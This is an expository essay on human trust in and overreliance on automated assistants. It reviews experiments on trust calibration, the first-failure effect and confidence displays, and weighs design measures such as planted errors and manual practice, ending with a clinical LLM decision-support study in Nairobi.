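In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray used a simulated pasteurisation plant to study how trust changes. Operators could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and they rated their trust as the automation developed faults. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that a fault affected trust over several trials. After a temporary fault, trust fell and then gradually recovered. According to Lee and See, trust kept falling during a lasting fault until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

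A simple equation describes a delay of this kind. Let T be the operator's trust, C the trust that the system currently deserves, and τ a constant that is larger for people who adjust more slowly. Then

dT/dt = (C − T)/τ,

and if C stays the same, trust after a time t is

T = C + (T₀ − C)e^(−t/τ),

where T₀ is the trust she started with.

Suppose an operator's trust is 90 out of 100, a fault lowers the deserved level to 60, and τ is five trials. Five trials later her trust has fallen only to 71, so she has relied on the faulty system too much. If an engineer then repairs it, the deserved level returns to 90 at once, but after five more trials her trust has climbed only to 83, so she still trusts the repaired system too little.

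Trust in the simulated plant didn't always recover completely. Lee and See suggest this may be because an operator who has taken over a pump by hand can't see how well the automatic controller would have run it, so she misses the evidence that would correct her distrust. Overtrust can also sustain itself, because people may watch a trusted system less and miss some of its faults. These loops could turn a small initial difference in trust between two operators into a large one if only one of them switches the automation on.

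The first loop is weaker with a spell-checker, because its red lines appear whether or not the writer acts on them, so she can see when the checker improves. The second loop may be stronger, because she learns of a miss only if she rereads the text or someone else points it out.

Trust also depends on the kind of fault. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error, presumably because operators could allow for the constant one. A fault in one controller did not reduce trust in others that worked independently, so people can distrust one part of a system and still trust the rest when the parts are visibly separate. When automation was unreliable at first and then improved, people trusted and used it less than its later performance justified.

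Operators also compared the automation with their own abilities, and were more inclined to work by hand when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low. Lee's model of how trust and self-confidence changed over time, together with each operator's general bias for or against automation, accounted for 61 to 87 per cent of the variation in the use of three controllers. This very good fit doesn't show that trust alone would predict as much, because a model of behaviour over time can also be based on the fact that someone using a controller now will probably still be using it a few minutes later.

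### The first failure

Operators who have never seen the assistant fail have little reason to doubt it, so its first failure should be especially hard for them to handle. This is known as the *first-failure effect*. They may miss the failure or respond slowly, and after noticing it they may trust the assistant less than its reliability justifies.

Wickens and colleagues tested the immediate effect of an aid's failure in a simulated environmental control process. One group diagnosed problems without help, while others had an aid that worked perfectly for several trials and then, without warning, either disappeared or gave wrong advice. Both failures made diagnosis slower and less accurate and increased workload, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did.

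When advice disappears, people still have to work out the answer, and they may be slow because they are used to relying on advice. Wrong advice gives them an answer, so they need a reason to look for another. A spell-checker's misses fall between these two cases. The checker gives no wrong advice about "role", but it leaves the word unmarked, as it would if the word were right. The writer can't see that help is missing, so the experiment probably understates the harm an unmarked error can do.

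Wickens and colleagues measured only the first failure, and the evidence that later ones are easier to catch is mixed. Thackray and Touchstone's aided participants were slower than the unaided group on the first pair of aircraft that the aid missed but not on the last, mainly because the unaided group had slowed down by then. In the 1993 experiment, participants whose automation had constant reliability met failures repeatedly and still overlooked most of them, so experiencing failures isn't enough to make people notice the next one.

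Some evidence suggests that people judge an assistant too harshly after it fails. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, perhaps because they expect it to be perfect and give its errors too much weight. But Skitka's participants also underrated their aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions, so a low opinion of an assistant's average performance evidently doesn't keep people from following bad advice in a particular case.

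### Acting on a flag and relying on silence

A checker can lead people to act by flagging something, or to do nothing by staying silent. In 2001, Meyer called the first response *compliance* and the second *reliance*, a narrower use of the word than Lee and See's. A writer may take every red underline seriously and still reread the rest of the text, or she may ignore most of the underlines and never reread.

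False alarms should mainly affect how she responds to flags, while misses should mainly affect how she responds when nothing is flagged. Suppose one word in twenty in a difficult text is wrong, and a checker flags 80 per cent of the wrong words and 5 per cent of the correct ones. The table shows what happens when either the false alarm rate or the miss rate doubles.

| | Chance that a flagged word is wrong | Chance that an unflagged word is wrong |
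|---|---|---|
| Original checker | 46% | 1.1% |
| Twice as many false alarms | 30% | 1.2% |
| Twice as many misses | 39% | 2.2% |

Extra false alarms make a flag much less informative but leave the risk of an error in unflagged words almost unchanged. Extra misses double that risk and also make flags somewhat less informative. A writer with well-calibrated trust would examine each flag more critically when false alarms increase and reread more when misses increase.

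People do adjust their response to alarms in this way. Lee and See cite an experiment by Bliss and others in which people responded to warnings more slowly when there were false alarms. Rumours that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this effect. People also adjust to misses when they have a chance to see them, since the study by May and others found that people detected failures better when the automation was less reliable.

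False alarms are easier to notice than misses. A writer knows at once that the red line under her own surname is a false alarm, but she may never learn that the checker failed to flag "role". She therefore learns how far to trust a flag much faster than she learns how far to trust the absence of one.

This may help explain an apparent conflict in the research. Wickens and colleagues note that, in systems that only give alerts, false alarms cause people more trouble than misses. But researchers who measure trouble by changes in trust or willingness to respond will find little effect from misses that nobody noticed, even if those misses do the most harm.

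This also tempts designers to raise the threshold for flagging a word. Users will then see fewer false alarms and probably trust the checker more, although they should trust it less when it doesn't flag a word. The Air Force's Auto GCAS avoided this trade-off by waiting for better evidence, but a spell-checker gains no new evidence about a word by waiting.

### Does stated trust predict checking?

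Asking people how much they trust an assistant is much easier than recording how often they check its work. If their answers predicted how often they check, a hospital could use a questionnaire to find staff who trust the assistant too much.

The results are discouraging. Bagheri and Jamieson found no link between stated trust and monitoring, and Bailey and Scerbo found a link only after pooling two experiments. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh and others in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53 per cent of failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 19 per cent. The questionnaire should predict the opposite, which is what Prinzel and colleagues later found. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the evidence, but present this as an idea to investigate.

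Small samples may explain some of the inconsistency. In a study of 40 people, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.31 in either direction to reach the usual level of significance. If the true correlation between trust and checking were −0.2, researchers would need nearly 200 people to have a good chance of finding it. Single experiments could therefore miss a weak link, but such a link would help little in predicting which doctors are likely to overlook a wrong dose.

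Lee's last experiment found a clearer connection, with operators monitoring automation more often when they didn't trust it. This result doesn't have to conflict with the others. Ratings are hard to compare between people because one person's "seven" may be another's "five". But an operator who rates one controller lower than another, or lower than she did yesterday, is using her own scale each time. Her ratings may show which systems she will watch more closely, even if they can't show whether she watches more than her colleague does.

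Trust is more closely related to following advice than to checking, but the strength of the relation varies. In their first experiment, Pharmer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between how much students said they trusted Caskade and how often they followed its advice. In their second, the correlation was 0.59 for students who saw how confident the software was and 0.67 for those who didn't. Trust thus accounted for 20 to 45 per cent of the differences in how often students followed the advice. These figures may be too high, because the students rated their trust after the task and could have based their ratings on how often they remembered following the advice.

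Pharmer and colleagues also describe a 2024 meta-analysis in which Patton and Wickens found no significant correlation between people's trust in automation and their dependence on it. When experimenters changed the automation's reliability, the effect on trust was more than twice as large as the effect on dependence. A designer who improves an assistant and measures only trust may therefore greatly overestimate how much people's behaviour has changed.

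People may check an assistant's work more or less than their stated trust suggests, for ordinary reasons such as how much time they have. A writer on a deadline, for example, may send off a report unread even though she doesn't trust her checker. To find out whether people rely on an assistant too much, researchers therefore have to plant errors in its output and count how many go uncorrected.

### Showing the assistant's confidence

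If people can't tell which advice is wrong, an assistant could show its confidence level. Wickens and colleagues recommended that decision aids indicate lower confidence when conditions are uncertain, so that people are less likely to follow wrong advice.

Pharmer and colleagues tried this in their second experiment, with 56 students. Caskade was now wrong in 8 of its 32 recommendations to turn. Half of the students also saw a percentage with each recommendation showing the software's confidence, which was lower when the choice of direction was harder.

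| Students who followed the recommendation | Confidence shown | Confidence not shown |
|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| When it was wrong | 60.6% | 51.3% |

Students who saw the confidence display followed wrong recommendations more often, but the difference of 9 percentage points was not statistically significant. Judging by the published standard errors, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 26. The experiment therefore can't show that displaying confidence makes overreliance worse, but it can't rule out a substantial increase.

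The numbers in the display may have been part of the problem.

| Difficulty of the encounter | Confidence shown | Recommendations that were right | Recommendations followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| High | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The software's real accuracy varied by 41 points, but its stated confidence varied by at most 15. In Lee and See's terms, the display itself had poor resolution. It understated the accuracy of the easy recommendations and overstated that of the hard ones. A student who believed the numbers completely would have concluded that every recommendation was more likely to be right than wrong.

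Whether a confidence figure should change a decision depends on how good the person is. Suppose that she has to choose between left and right, that she alone is right with probability q, and that the assistant is right with probability p. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the probability that the assistant is right is

p(1 − q)/[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)].

When they disagree, the assistant's chance of being right is above one half whenever p is greater than q. If the assistant's confidence is 67 per cent and she would be right 60 per cent of the time, that chance is about 57 per cent, so she should follow the assistant. If she would be right 75 per cent of the time, it falls to about 40 per cent and she should keep to her own choice. A display of the assistant's confidence is useful when it shows her that p has dropped below q. If the cases that are hard for the assistant are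 just as hard for her, p and q fall together and the display may never change what she should do.

The students also seem to have recognised the hard encounters from the feedback or from the screen. They followed the software less when the choice was difficult, although Pharmer and colleagues had expected them to rely on it more. They may not have needed a percentage to see that the choice was hard when turning left or right would take them past the other ship at almost the same distance.

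The passing distances are another reason not to treat the 60.6 per cent as a simple measure of overreliance. When Caskade was wrong, students who followed its advice passed the other ship at an average distance of 56 to 58 pixels, while those who rejected it passed at about 21. The advice counted as wrong because of its combined score, but following it was apparently safer than what students did instead. The paper's figures for these trials are also inconsistent. The text gives an average of 56.6 per cent for following wrong advice, but a table gives 46 per cent for left turns and 54 per cent for right turns, which cannot average to 56.6.

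Pharmer and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which confidence displays helped, so one failed display doesn't show that such displays are useless. A better test would use an assistant whose stated confidence matches its real accuracy, and would include cases where the assistant is less likely than its user to be right.

### Explaining the advice

An explanation can describe how an assistant works in general or give the reason for one piece of advice. In both of their experiments, Pharmer and colleagues gave students a general explanation before they started, telling them that Caskade considered the rules of navigation as well as safety and efficiency. Under those rules, the students' ship should normally turn right and pass behind the other one, so a recommendation to turn left looked like a mistake.

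In an earlier study with a version of Caskade that ignored the rules, students followed 48 per cent of correct recommendations to turn left. In the first of the new experiments, students followed 61 per cent. They also followed fewer wrong recommendations, 68 per cent compared with 85. On the face of it, this is the effect a good explanation should have.

But Pharmer and colleagues had changed the algorithm and the scoring as well as the instructions since the earlier study, and they didn't assign students at random to the old and new versions. The explanation may have helped, or the new recommendations may have made more sense. The evidence on safety is also unclear, because the paper first reports that students kept the ships further apart than in the earlier study and later concludes that the distances were equivalent.

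The wider evidence is more favourable. In a 2023 meta-analysis that Pharmer and colleagues describe, Sargent and others found that greater *transparency* made people with automated aids more accurate and somewhat faster. Transparency included raw data and confidence ratings as well as explanations, so the average doesn't show which of them works. Transparency also made people depend more on the automation. If an aid is better than its users, depending on it more can raise their accuracy even when they are no better at spotting its errors, as it would have for Anna.

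An explanation can improve people's judgement only if it looks different when the advice is wrong. The checker in the business-letter experiment suggested changing "Multiple regression was run" to "Multiple regressions". It could also have given a reason, such as "'multiple' is normally followed by a plural noun". This is true, and would be a good reason to change "multiple reason" to "multiple reasons". A writer who knows that multiple regression is a statistical method would see that the rule doesn't apply here, but one who doesn't know this would have an extra reason to accept the error.

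A general explanation of what the assistant can't do avoids this problem, because it gives no reason to accept any particular correction. A notice such as "This checker does not look for real words used in the wrong place" would make the writer's trust more specific and help her know what to reread for. Lee and See cite research by Riley in which people kept relying on automation with a fault they knew about in advance, so disclosing a limitation doesn't necessarily make people abandon the assistant. But the writer still has to reread, and Skitka's participants did not check their aid reliably even though they had been warned about it.

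## Which design measures keep people checking, and what do they cost?

Warning people that the assistant makes mistakes is the easiest measure to implement, but on the evidence so far it is one of the weakest. Other measures let people experience the assistant's failures, or rearrange the work so that they have to look for errors themselves. In the algebra used earlier, such measures raise v₁, the share of the assistant's misses that the operator finds. They also take time, and some let extra errors through, so a measure is worthwhile only if it raises v₁ enough to outweigh these drawbacks.

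### Meeting failures in training

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared being told about an aid's failures with experiencing them. They had 23 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something went wrong, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps for dealing with it. Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and other readings. Each reading appeared for ten seconds at a time, so the researchers could use the clicks to measure how much each student checked.

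All the students learned to find faults by hand in a four-hour session. On a second day they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned everyone that it could fail and needed cross-checking. For about half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter gave feedback every 20 minutes to make sure they knew about both misses. For the others, it handled all ten correctly.

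The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid dealt correctly with the first nine, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid showed no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first miss | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second miss | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

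The percentages for the first miss represent eight of ten students and two of eleven. A gap that wide would rarely arise by chance, but with so few people its true size is very uncertain.

By the second miss, the students who had received only the warning had caught up with the trained students, because experiencing one real failure had the same effect as the training. This kind of training remedies the first-failure effect by letting people experience their first failure when overlooking it does no harm.

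Experiencing failures doesn't always keep people checking, though. In the 1993 study, it didn't do so for participants whose automation had constant reliability. The feedback in Bahner and colleagues' training may have mattered as much as the failures, since an operator learns nothing from a miss that nobody points out.

Seeing the aid miss faults made students check more when it reported none, but did not protect them from its wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the same laboratory with the opposite result, in which trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not check more when the aid reported no fault. People evidently learn to distrust the function that failed. A writer who has seen her checker miss "role" has a reason to reread unmarked text, but not to question its suggestion of "regressions", so her training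 has to include both kinds of failure.

Even thorough checking does not catch every error. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to reject it. These students would need more skill at interpreting the readings.

The main drawback is that the training takes time and requires a simulator that can reproduce the assistant's failures. It could also teach the wrong failure rate. In the experiment, the aid missed one fault in five during training and one in seven during the test, so the two rates were fairly close. If a real assistant misses one error in a thousand, trainees who see it miss one in five may check far too much, or may stop believing in the training once they start work. Telling them the real rate should help. Nobody retested the students weeks later, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would need a refresher.

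More time with an assistant is no substitute for experiencing its failures. In *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, Singh, Singh and Saha (2007) gave 80 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training with an automated engine monitor, then tested them for an hour. Those trained for 30 minutes detected 49.1 per cent of the malfunctions that the monitor missed, and those trained for 60 minutes detected 50.8 per cent. Judging by the published test statistic, the data are compatible with the longer training having any effect from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of about 11.

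The longer training made people respond faster and manage fuel better, but they did not learn to watch the monitor. The instructions may have contributed, because the experimenters told participants to pay attention only to tracking and fuel, even though participants also had to catch the monitor's failures within ten seconds.

### Planting errors that someone knows about

After training, people may use a reliable assistant for months without seeing it fail. Airports face a similar problem with X-ray screening, since real weapons are rare. Their software can insert a false image of a gun or a knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners who report the image see a message that it was a test, and those who don't are shown what they missed.

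Vigilance research gives two reasons to expect planted images to work. People report fewer signals as they learn how rare signals are, and planted images make signals less rare. Mackworth's watchers also improved when given feedback, and planted images provide it to screeners, who otherwise seldom learn that they missed a weapon. But this evidence is indirect. It comes mostly from experiments with clocks and similar displays, and it doesn't show how many more real weapons a screener will find.

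Some of the improvement may only reflect a greater willingness to stop bags. Suppose that 10 bags in 100,000 contain a weapon, and that a screener finds 68 per cent of the weapons and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the harmless bags. Planted images then lead her to expect more weapons, so she finds 80 per cent of them but wrongly stops 10 per cent of the harmless bags. Her d′, which measures how well she distinguishes weapons from harmless items, stays at about 2.1. The airport finds about one more weapon and searches about 5,000 more harmless bags. That trade may be worthwhile at an airport but not in an office.

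If the planted images instead prevent lapses of attention, her detections can rise with a much smaller increase in false alarms. An airport that records only how many planted images its screeners find can't tell which of these has happened. It also can't tell whether screeners have learned to spot the planted images in particular, perhaps because their edges look slightly wrong. To check for this, staff would have to send realistic dummy weapons through the machine in real bags.

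Planted cases are also a good way to measure v₁, because the number of planted errors is known. In ordinary work, an error that both the assistant and the operator miss leaves no record unless it later causes trouble. If an operator finds 70 out of 100 planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between about 61 and 79 per cent.

A spell-checker could run a similar test by changing a correct "roll" to "role", waiting until the writer says she has finished, and then showing her whether she caught it. The software would have to restore the right word before the report leaves her computer. The planted error should resemble those the checker really misses, because leaving a "recieve" unmarked would train her to look for misspellings, which the checker normally finds without her. She should know in advance that the software plants errors, and the designer has to be sure that a crash can't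 leave one in the text.

### Why not make the assistant less reliable?

When Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh varied the reliability of their automatic routine in 1993, people noticed many more of its failures. The 2007 experiment had a similar result, with participants detecting 59 per cent of failures when reliability changed every ten minutes and 41 per cent when it stayed constant. One researcher worked on both studies, so the second isn't a fully independent replication.

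A designer could conclude that an assistant should perform badly some of the time. Judging this idea requires counting the errors that both the routine and the person miss. In the 2007 experiment, the constant routine caught 87.5 per cent of malfunctions. The varying routine alternated between 87.5 and 56.25 per cent, so on average it missed more than twice as many. The table combines these figures with the share of the routine's misses that people also overlooked in each experiment.

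| Of every 100 malfunctions | Missed by the routine | Also overlooked, at 1993 detection rates | Also overlooked, at 2007 detection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reliability | 12.5 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| Varying reliability | 28.1 | 5.1 | 11.5 |

On the 1993 figures, the varying routine gives the better overall result even though it is the worse routine. On the 2007 figures it does more harm than good, and participants would have had to detect about 74 per cent of its misses for it to break even. Both columns are approximate, because the 1993 detection rate for constant reliability combines people who had a good routine with people who had a poor one, and the calculation assumes that people detected the same share of misses in good and bad periods.

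Part of the apparent gain in alertness may also reflect a greater readiness to respond, since people with the varying routine in the 2007 study raised more false alarms. They also faced more failures, whereas the 1993 experiment kept the average number about equal.

Even if the total improved, deliberate degradation would be hard to defend. The software would not flag a fatal dose that it could have caught, and if the doctor overlooked it too, the patient would receive it. With a planted case, the software records the error and corrects it afterwards, whether or not the person finds it, and she learns what happened. An operator whose assistant secretly gets worse can't tell a deliberate failure from a real one, and she may stop trusting it altogether, as Bainbridge warned.

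Suppose the constant routine in 2007 had also withheld another 15.6 alarms per 100 malfunctions as tests, and restored each alarm before its absence mattered. If the tests had kept people as alert as the varying routine did, people would have overlooked only 5.1 malfunctions per 100. This calculation assumes that people react to tests as they do to real failures, which neither experiment examined. Operators might instead assume that every unflagged problem is a test and that someone else will deal with it.

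Withholding an alarm to test whether people are checking is safe only if showing it later does no harm. A hospital could withhold a warning about a dangerous dose to see whether the doctor notices, then show it before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. Delaying a collision warning to test whether a driver is watching the road could cause a crash.

### Giving the task back for a while

Operators can also re-engage with an automated task by doing it themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, using three half-hour sessions of a flight simulation. Participants did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes and then gave it back. In another group, only participants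 whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did the same. Control groups kept the routine on throughout.

Everyone detected few of the routine's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that had the chance to take over detected significantly more. The improvement lasted into the remaining 40 minutes.

Working by hand may have helped by reminding people what a malfunction looks like, or by giving them practice in responding, which the computer simulation of learned non-response would predict. It may also have been a break from monotony, like the telephone call in Mackworth's experiment. Adding a group that spent the same ten minutes on an unrelated task would help separate these explanations.

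Later work gives this measure only limited support, so the case for it still depends heavily on the 1996 experiment. In *Return to Manual Control After Monitoring Automated Systems*, Avril, Navarro and colleagues (2020) gave some of their 80 students two manual sessions during 90 minutes of monitoring, which affected how long the students looked at the automated task. But Duley and colleagues found that people can look at a display and still miss its failures. In *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, all 60 participants returned to manual control. There was no group that stayed automated for comparison, so any improvement could have come from practice.

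Handing over only to people who are monitoring badly leaves the others alone, but it requires knowing which failures each person has missed. The experimenters knew because they had created the failures. A real control room would need planted cases to get the same information.

How often operators would have to work without the automation depends on how long the benefit lasts. If it wears off after the 40 minutes that the experiment covered, they would have to work by hand for ten minutes in every fifty, or a fifth of the time. If it lasts a week, they would have to do so for only about ten minutes a week.

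Each exchange of control also burdens the operator. When she takes over, she needs to know the current state of the system, and her workload can stay higher for a while afterwards. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013) gives these burdens as the reason why cycling between manual and automatic control is a problematic long-term strategy. The US Army was still studying the problem in a project that ended in September 2025, reported in Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*.

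People may also object to a machine that decides when they have to work. Taylor, Garcia and colleagues showed participants photographs and videos of driving and asked how they would like to divide the tasks with an automated car. Participants said they preferred to allocate the tasks themselves, though they were only imagining the journeys. A driver who chooses when to take over can avoid a hand-over at a bad moment, but she may also never take over, especially if her attention has drifted.

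### Practising without the assistant

Ten minutes of manual control might restore attention, but it won't rebuild a skill that has faded over years. For that, people need regular work without the assistant, and enough of it to stay skilled at finding errors as well as doing the task.

Working some days without the assistant adds more errors when the assistant is better. For example, a writer leaves 20 errors out of 100 when working alone and 14 with a checker that catches 80 per cent, because she finds 30 per cent of the errors it misses. If she works without it one day in ten, she leaves the same number of errors overall if the practice raises that share to about 33 per cent on the other nine days. With a checker that catches 95 per cent, she leaves only 3.5 errors, and the practice would have to raise her share from 30 to about 67 per cent.

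She can avoid most of that drawback by writing and rereading the report on her own, then running the checker before she sends it. She gets the practice, the checker still catches what it can, and she sees which errors she missed. Plant operators can't undo an hour of bad control this way, so they need a simulator for practice.

No long-term experiment described here has measured how much unaided work is needed to maintain a skill. The case for unaided work rests on the learning experiments and on reports such as the one about accountants who had forgotten routine tasks. Unaided work also shouldn't be expected to cure inattention. Singh and colleagues mention an earlier study by Sharma and Singh in which extra manual practice did not reduce complacency towards an automated task.

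### Deciding before seeing the advice

Software can also require people to work first in every case, by withholding its advice until they have recorded their own answer. They then can't use the advice in place of a search, or take the absence of a flag as reassurance while they are still looking.

*Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems* (Fischer, 2024) describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people saw a system's explanation after a delay, on request, or only once they had made a decision. Such measures can reduce overreliance, but people liked the most effective ones least.

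A company that keeps whichever version its users rate higher could therefore discard a measure that works. It could also keep one that doesn't work. In another experiment Fischer describes, Cabitza and colleagues gave doctors evidence both for and against a decision. The doctors liked the chance to reflect, but their decisions were no more accurate.

People's dislike is understandable. Rereading a 10,000-word report at 200 words a minute takes 50 minutes, and a writer who must do this before the checker will run loses much of the time it was supposed to save her. The rule is easier to justify for a few important decisions, such as the dose of a dangerous drug, than for every word of a report.

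Who benefits depends partly on how good people's own judgement is. Suppose an assistant chooses correctly between two options in 90 cases out of 100, and its errors are independent of the person's. The table shows how often a person who decides first will disagree with the assistant.

| Accuracy of the person alone | Disagreements per 100 cases | Disagreements in which the assistant is wrong |
|---|---|---|
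| 90% | 18 | 9 |
| 60% | 42 | 6 |

The more accurate person gets a prompt to look again at nine of the assistant's ten errors, and half of her prompts point to such an error. The less accurate person gets more than twice as many prompts, but only one in seven points to an error by the assistant. She might do better to accept its advice and spend the time learning the task. If either person finds the same cases hard as the assistant does, deciding before seeing its advice exposes fewer of its errors.

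Deciding before seeing the assistant's answer ensures that people look at the case, but they still have to judge which answer is better when the two differ. Some of the general practitioners in Goddard and colleagues' study gave up correct answers after seeing the assistant's.

A rule that radiologists must read a mammogram before seeing the software's marks may fail if nothing enforces it. A radiologist in a hurry can glance at the image and wait for the marks. Software that hides the marks until she has recorded her suspicions would make that harder. She could still enter a careless answer just to see the marks, so the hospital would have to check the quality of her first answers as well as whether she recorded them.

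Fischer proposes a milder approach: the system asks the doctor questions about its advice, such as whether she would recommend the same treatment if the patient were two years older. In a 2023 study by Danry and colleagues, framing explanations as questions improved people's judgement. It is unknown whether doctors would keep thinking about the questions after seeing many of them, and Fischer acknowledges that they could become a nuisance.

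### Holding people accountable

A person who expects to justify her decisions has a reason to gather evidence for them. An assistant can weaken that reason if she feels it has taken over part of the responsibility. Skitka asked participants whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people performed better when the researchers held them accountable. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots of aircraft with automated cockpits made no significant difference to their performance in a flight simulator.

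Pilots already answer for the safety of their aircraft, so an experimenter's instruction may add little to the responsibility they feel, while a student who takes part for course credit starts with almost none. Mosier and colleagues also looked afterwards at pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance, regardless of what the experimenters had told them. This feeling seemed to matter more than the instruction. But careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so the comparison doesn't show that making people feel accountable would make them careful.

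How carefully people check also depends on which decisions they have to account for. If a hospital reviews only the cases in which a doctor overrode the software, following the software becomes the safe choice for her, even when it is wrong. If the hospital reviews only harmful errors, she may order unnecessary tests to protect herself. Reviewing both correct and incorrect advice, whether she accepted or rejected it, would give her a reason to judge each case properly, but would take much more of the reviewers' time.

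Accountability also doesn't help someone who lacks the time or information to check. An operator responsible for thirty alarms a minute can't investigate them all, however seriously she takes her job. Blaming her for the one she missed treats a badly designed job as a fault in the person doing it, an error that Dekker and Hollnagel criticised.

### Matching the measure to the problem

Designers should choose a measure based on why people miss errors. For example, confidence displays and explanations won't help a writer who knows what her checker misses but doesn't reread her work, unless they get her to reread it.

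| Measure | Problem it mainly treats | Main cost | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that the assistant can fail | Trust | Almost none | Weak by itself in Skitka's experiment and that of Bahner and colleagues |
| Failures in training | Trust in the function that failed | Training time and a simulator | Two experiments from one laboratory, with small groups in the one described in detail |
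| Longer ordinary training | Skill at the other tasks | Training time | No clear gain in monitoring |
| Planted cases, revealed afterwards | Attention | Time and possibly more false alarms | Indirect, from vigilance research |
| Temporary return to manual control | Attention | Hand-overs and time without automation | One controlled experiment with a clear gain in detection; later support is limited |
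| Regular unaided practice | Skill | Time, or extra errors if nobody checks afterwards | Inferred from research on learning |
| Deciding before seeing advice | Attention | Time and users' dislike | Can reduce overreliance, but people may still switch to wrong advice |
| Accountability | Attention | Defensive decisions and reviewers' time | Better performance in one study, no significant effect on professional pilots in another |

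## Do assistants built on language models change the problem?

A simple spell-checker can't find "role-out", but a language model usually can. It has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to occur together, and "the role-out of the new payroll system" is an unlikely phrase. A language model would probably have caught that error for the writer who sent off her report without rereading it. But it can't detect a wrong starting date for the payroll system unless someone has supplied the right one. She still has errors to find, and they are harder for her to predict.

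### A second reader in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most of the care comes from clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and treat almost every kind of illness. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes AI Consult, software that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes while the patient is still there. Each time she finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the model reviews what she has written so far. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell offers advice that she can open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen until she acknowledges it, but she can still keep her decision.

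Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. In an earlier version, clinicians had to ask for a review, and they did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. Penda then tried running the review when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained her plan and found it awkward to take back. Another version showed only the red alerts. Clinicians kept waiting in case one was coming, so the developers added the green tick. The tick ended the waiting, but it also gave clinicians an explicit reason to think their work was correct.

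For the study, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Together, the two groups saw nearly 40,000 patients between late January and mid-April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the software, then rated the written records of 5,666 visits. The table covers the period after the first month. Its percentages are approximate because they are calculated backwards from the published reductions.

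| Share of visits with an error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% |

Diagnostic errors fell by 16 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 24) and treatment errors by 13 per cent (7 to 18). OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the raters, so independent confirmation matters. The raters saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement, especially in medical histories, may have been in what clinicians recorded rather than what they did. Those with AI Consult also spent more time on each patient, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

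Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. That makes the error rates uncertain, but the disagreement probably didn't create the difference between the groups, since the raters didn't know who was in which group.

#### Fewer errors before the first alert

Among clinicians who had AI Consult, the share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent as the weeks passed. Among the others, for whom the software ran without displaying anything, the share stayed between 45 and 50 per cent. The first group's share should have risen if those clinicians had started leaving their errors for the software to catch. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes.

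This is some of the best evidence against complacency from ordinary work, but the red responses are the model's judgements, not errors that physicians confirmed. Clinicians may have learned to write notes that avoided red responses. When Korom and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate the records, its ratings showed a 22 per cent reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13 per cent in the physicians' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that the gap could exist because clinicians adapted to a language model's standards.

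Penda also monitored how clinicians responded to red alerts. In the first month, clinicians often left them unresolved, and the reduction in treatment errors was only about 4 per cent and not statistically significant. Penda then made the software faster, arranged coaching by colleagues and told each clinician how she ranked at resolving red alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 per cent, while the equivalent figure for the comparison group stayed at 40 per cent. Clinicians who know that Penda is counting their red alerts have a reason to avoid them that has little to do with the software's advice.

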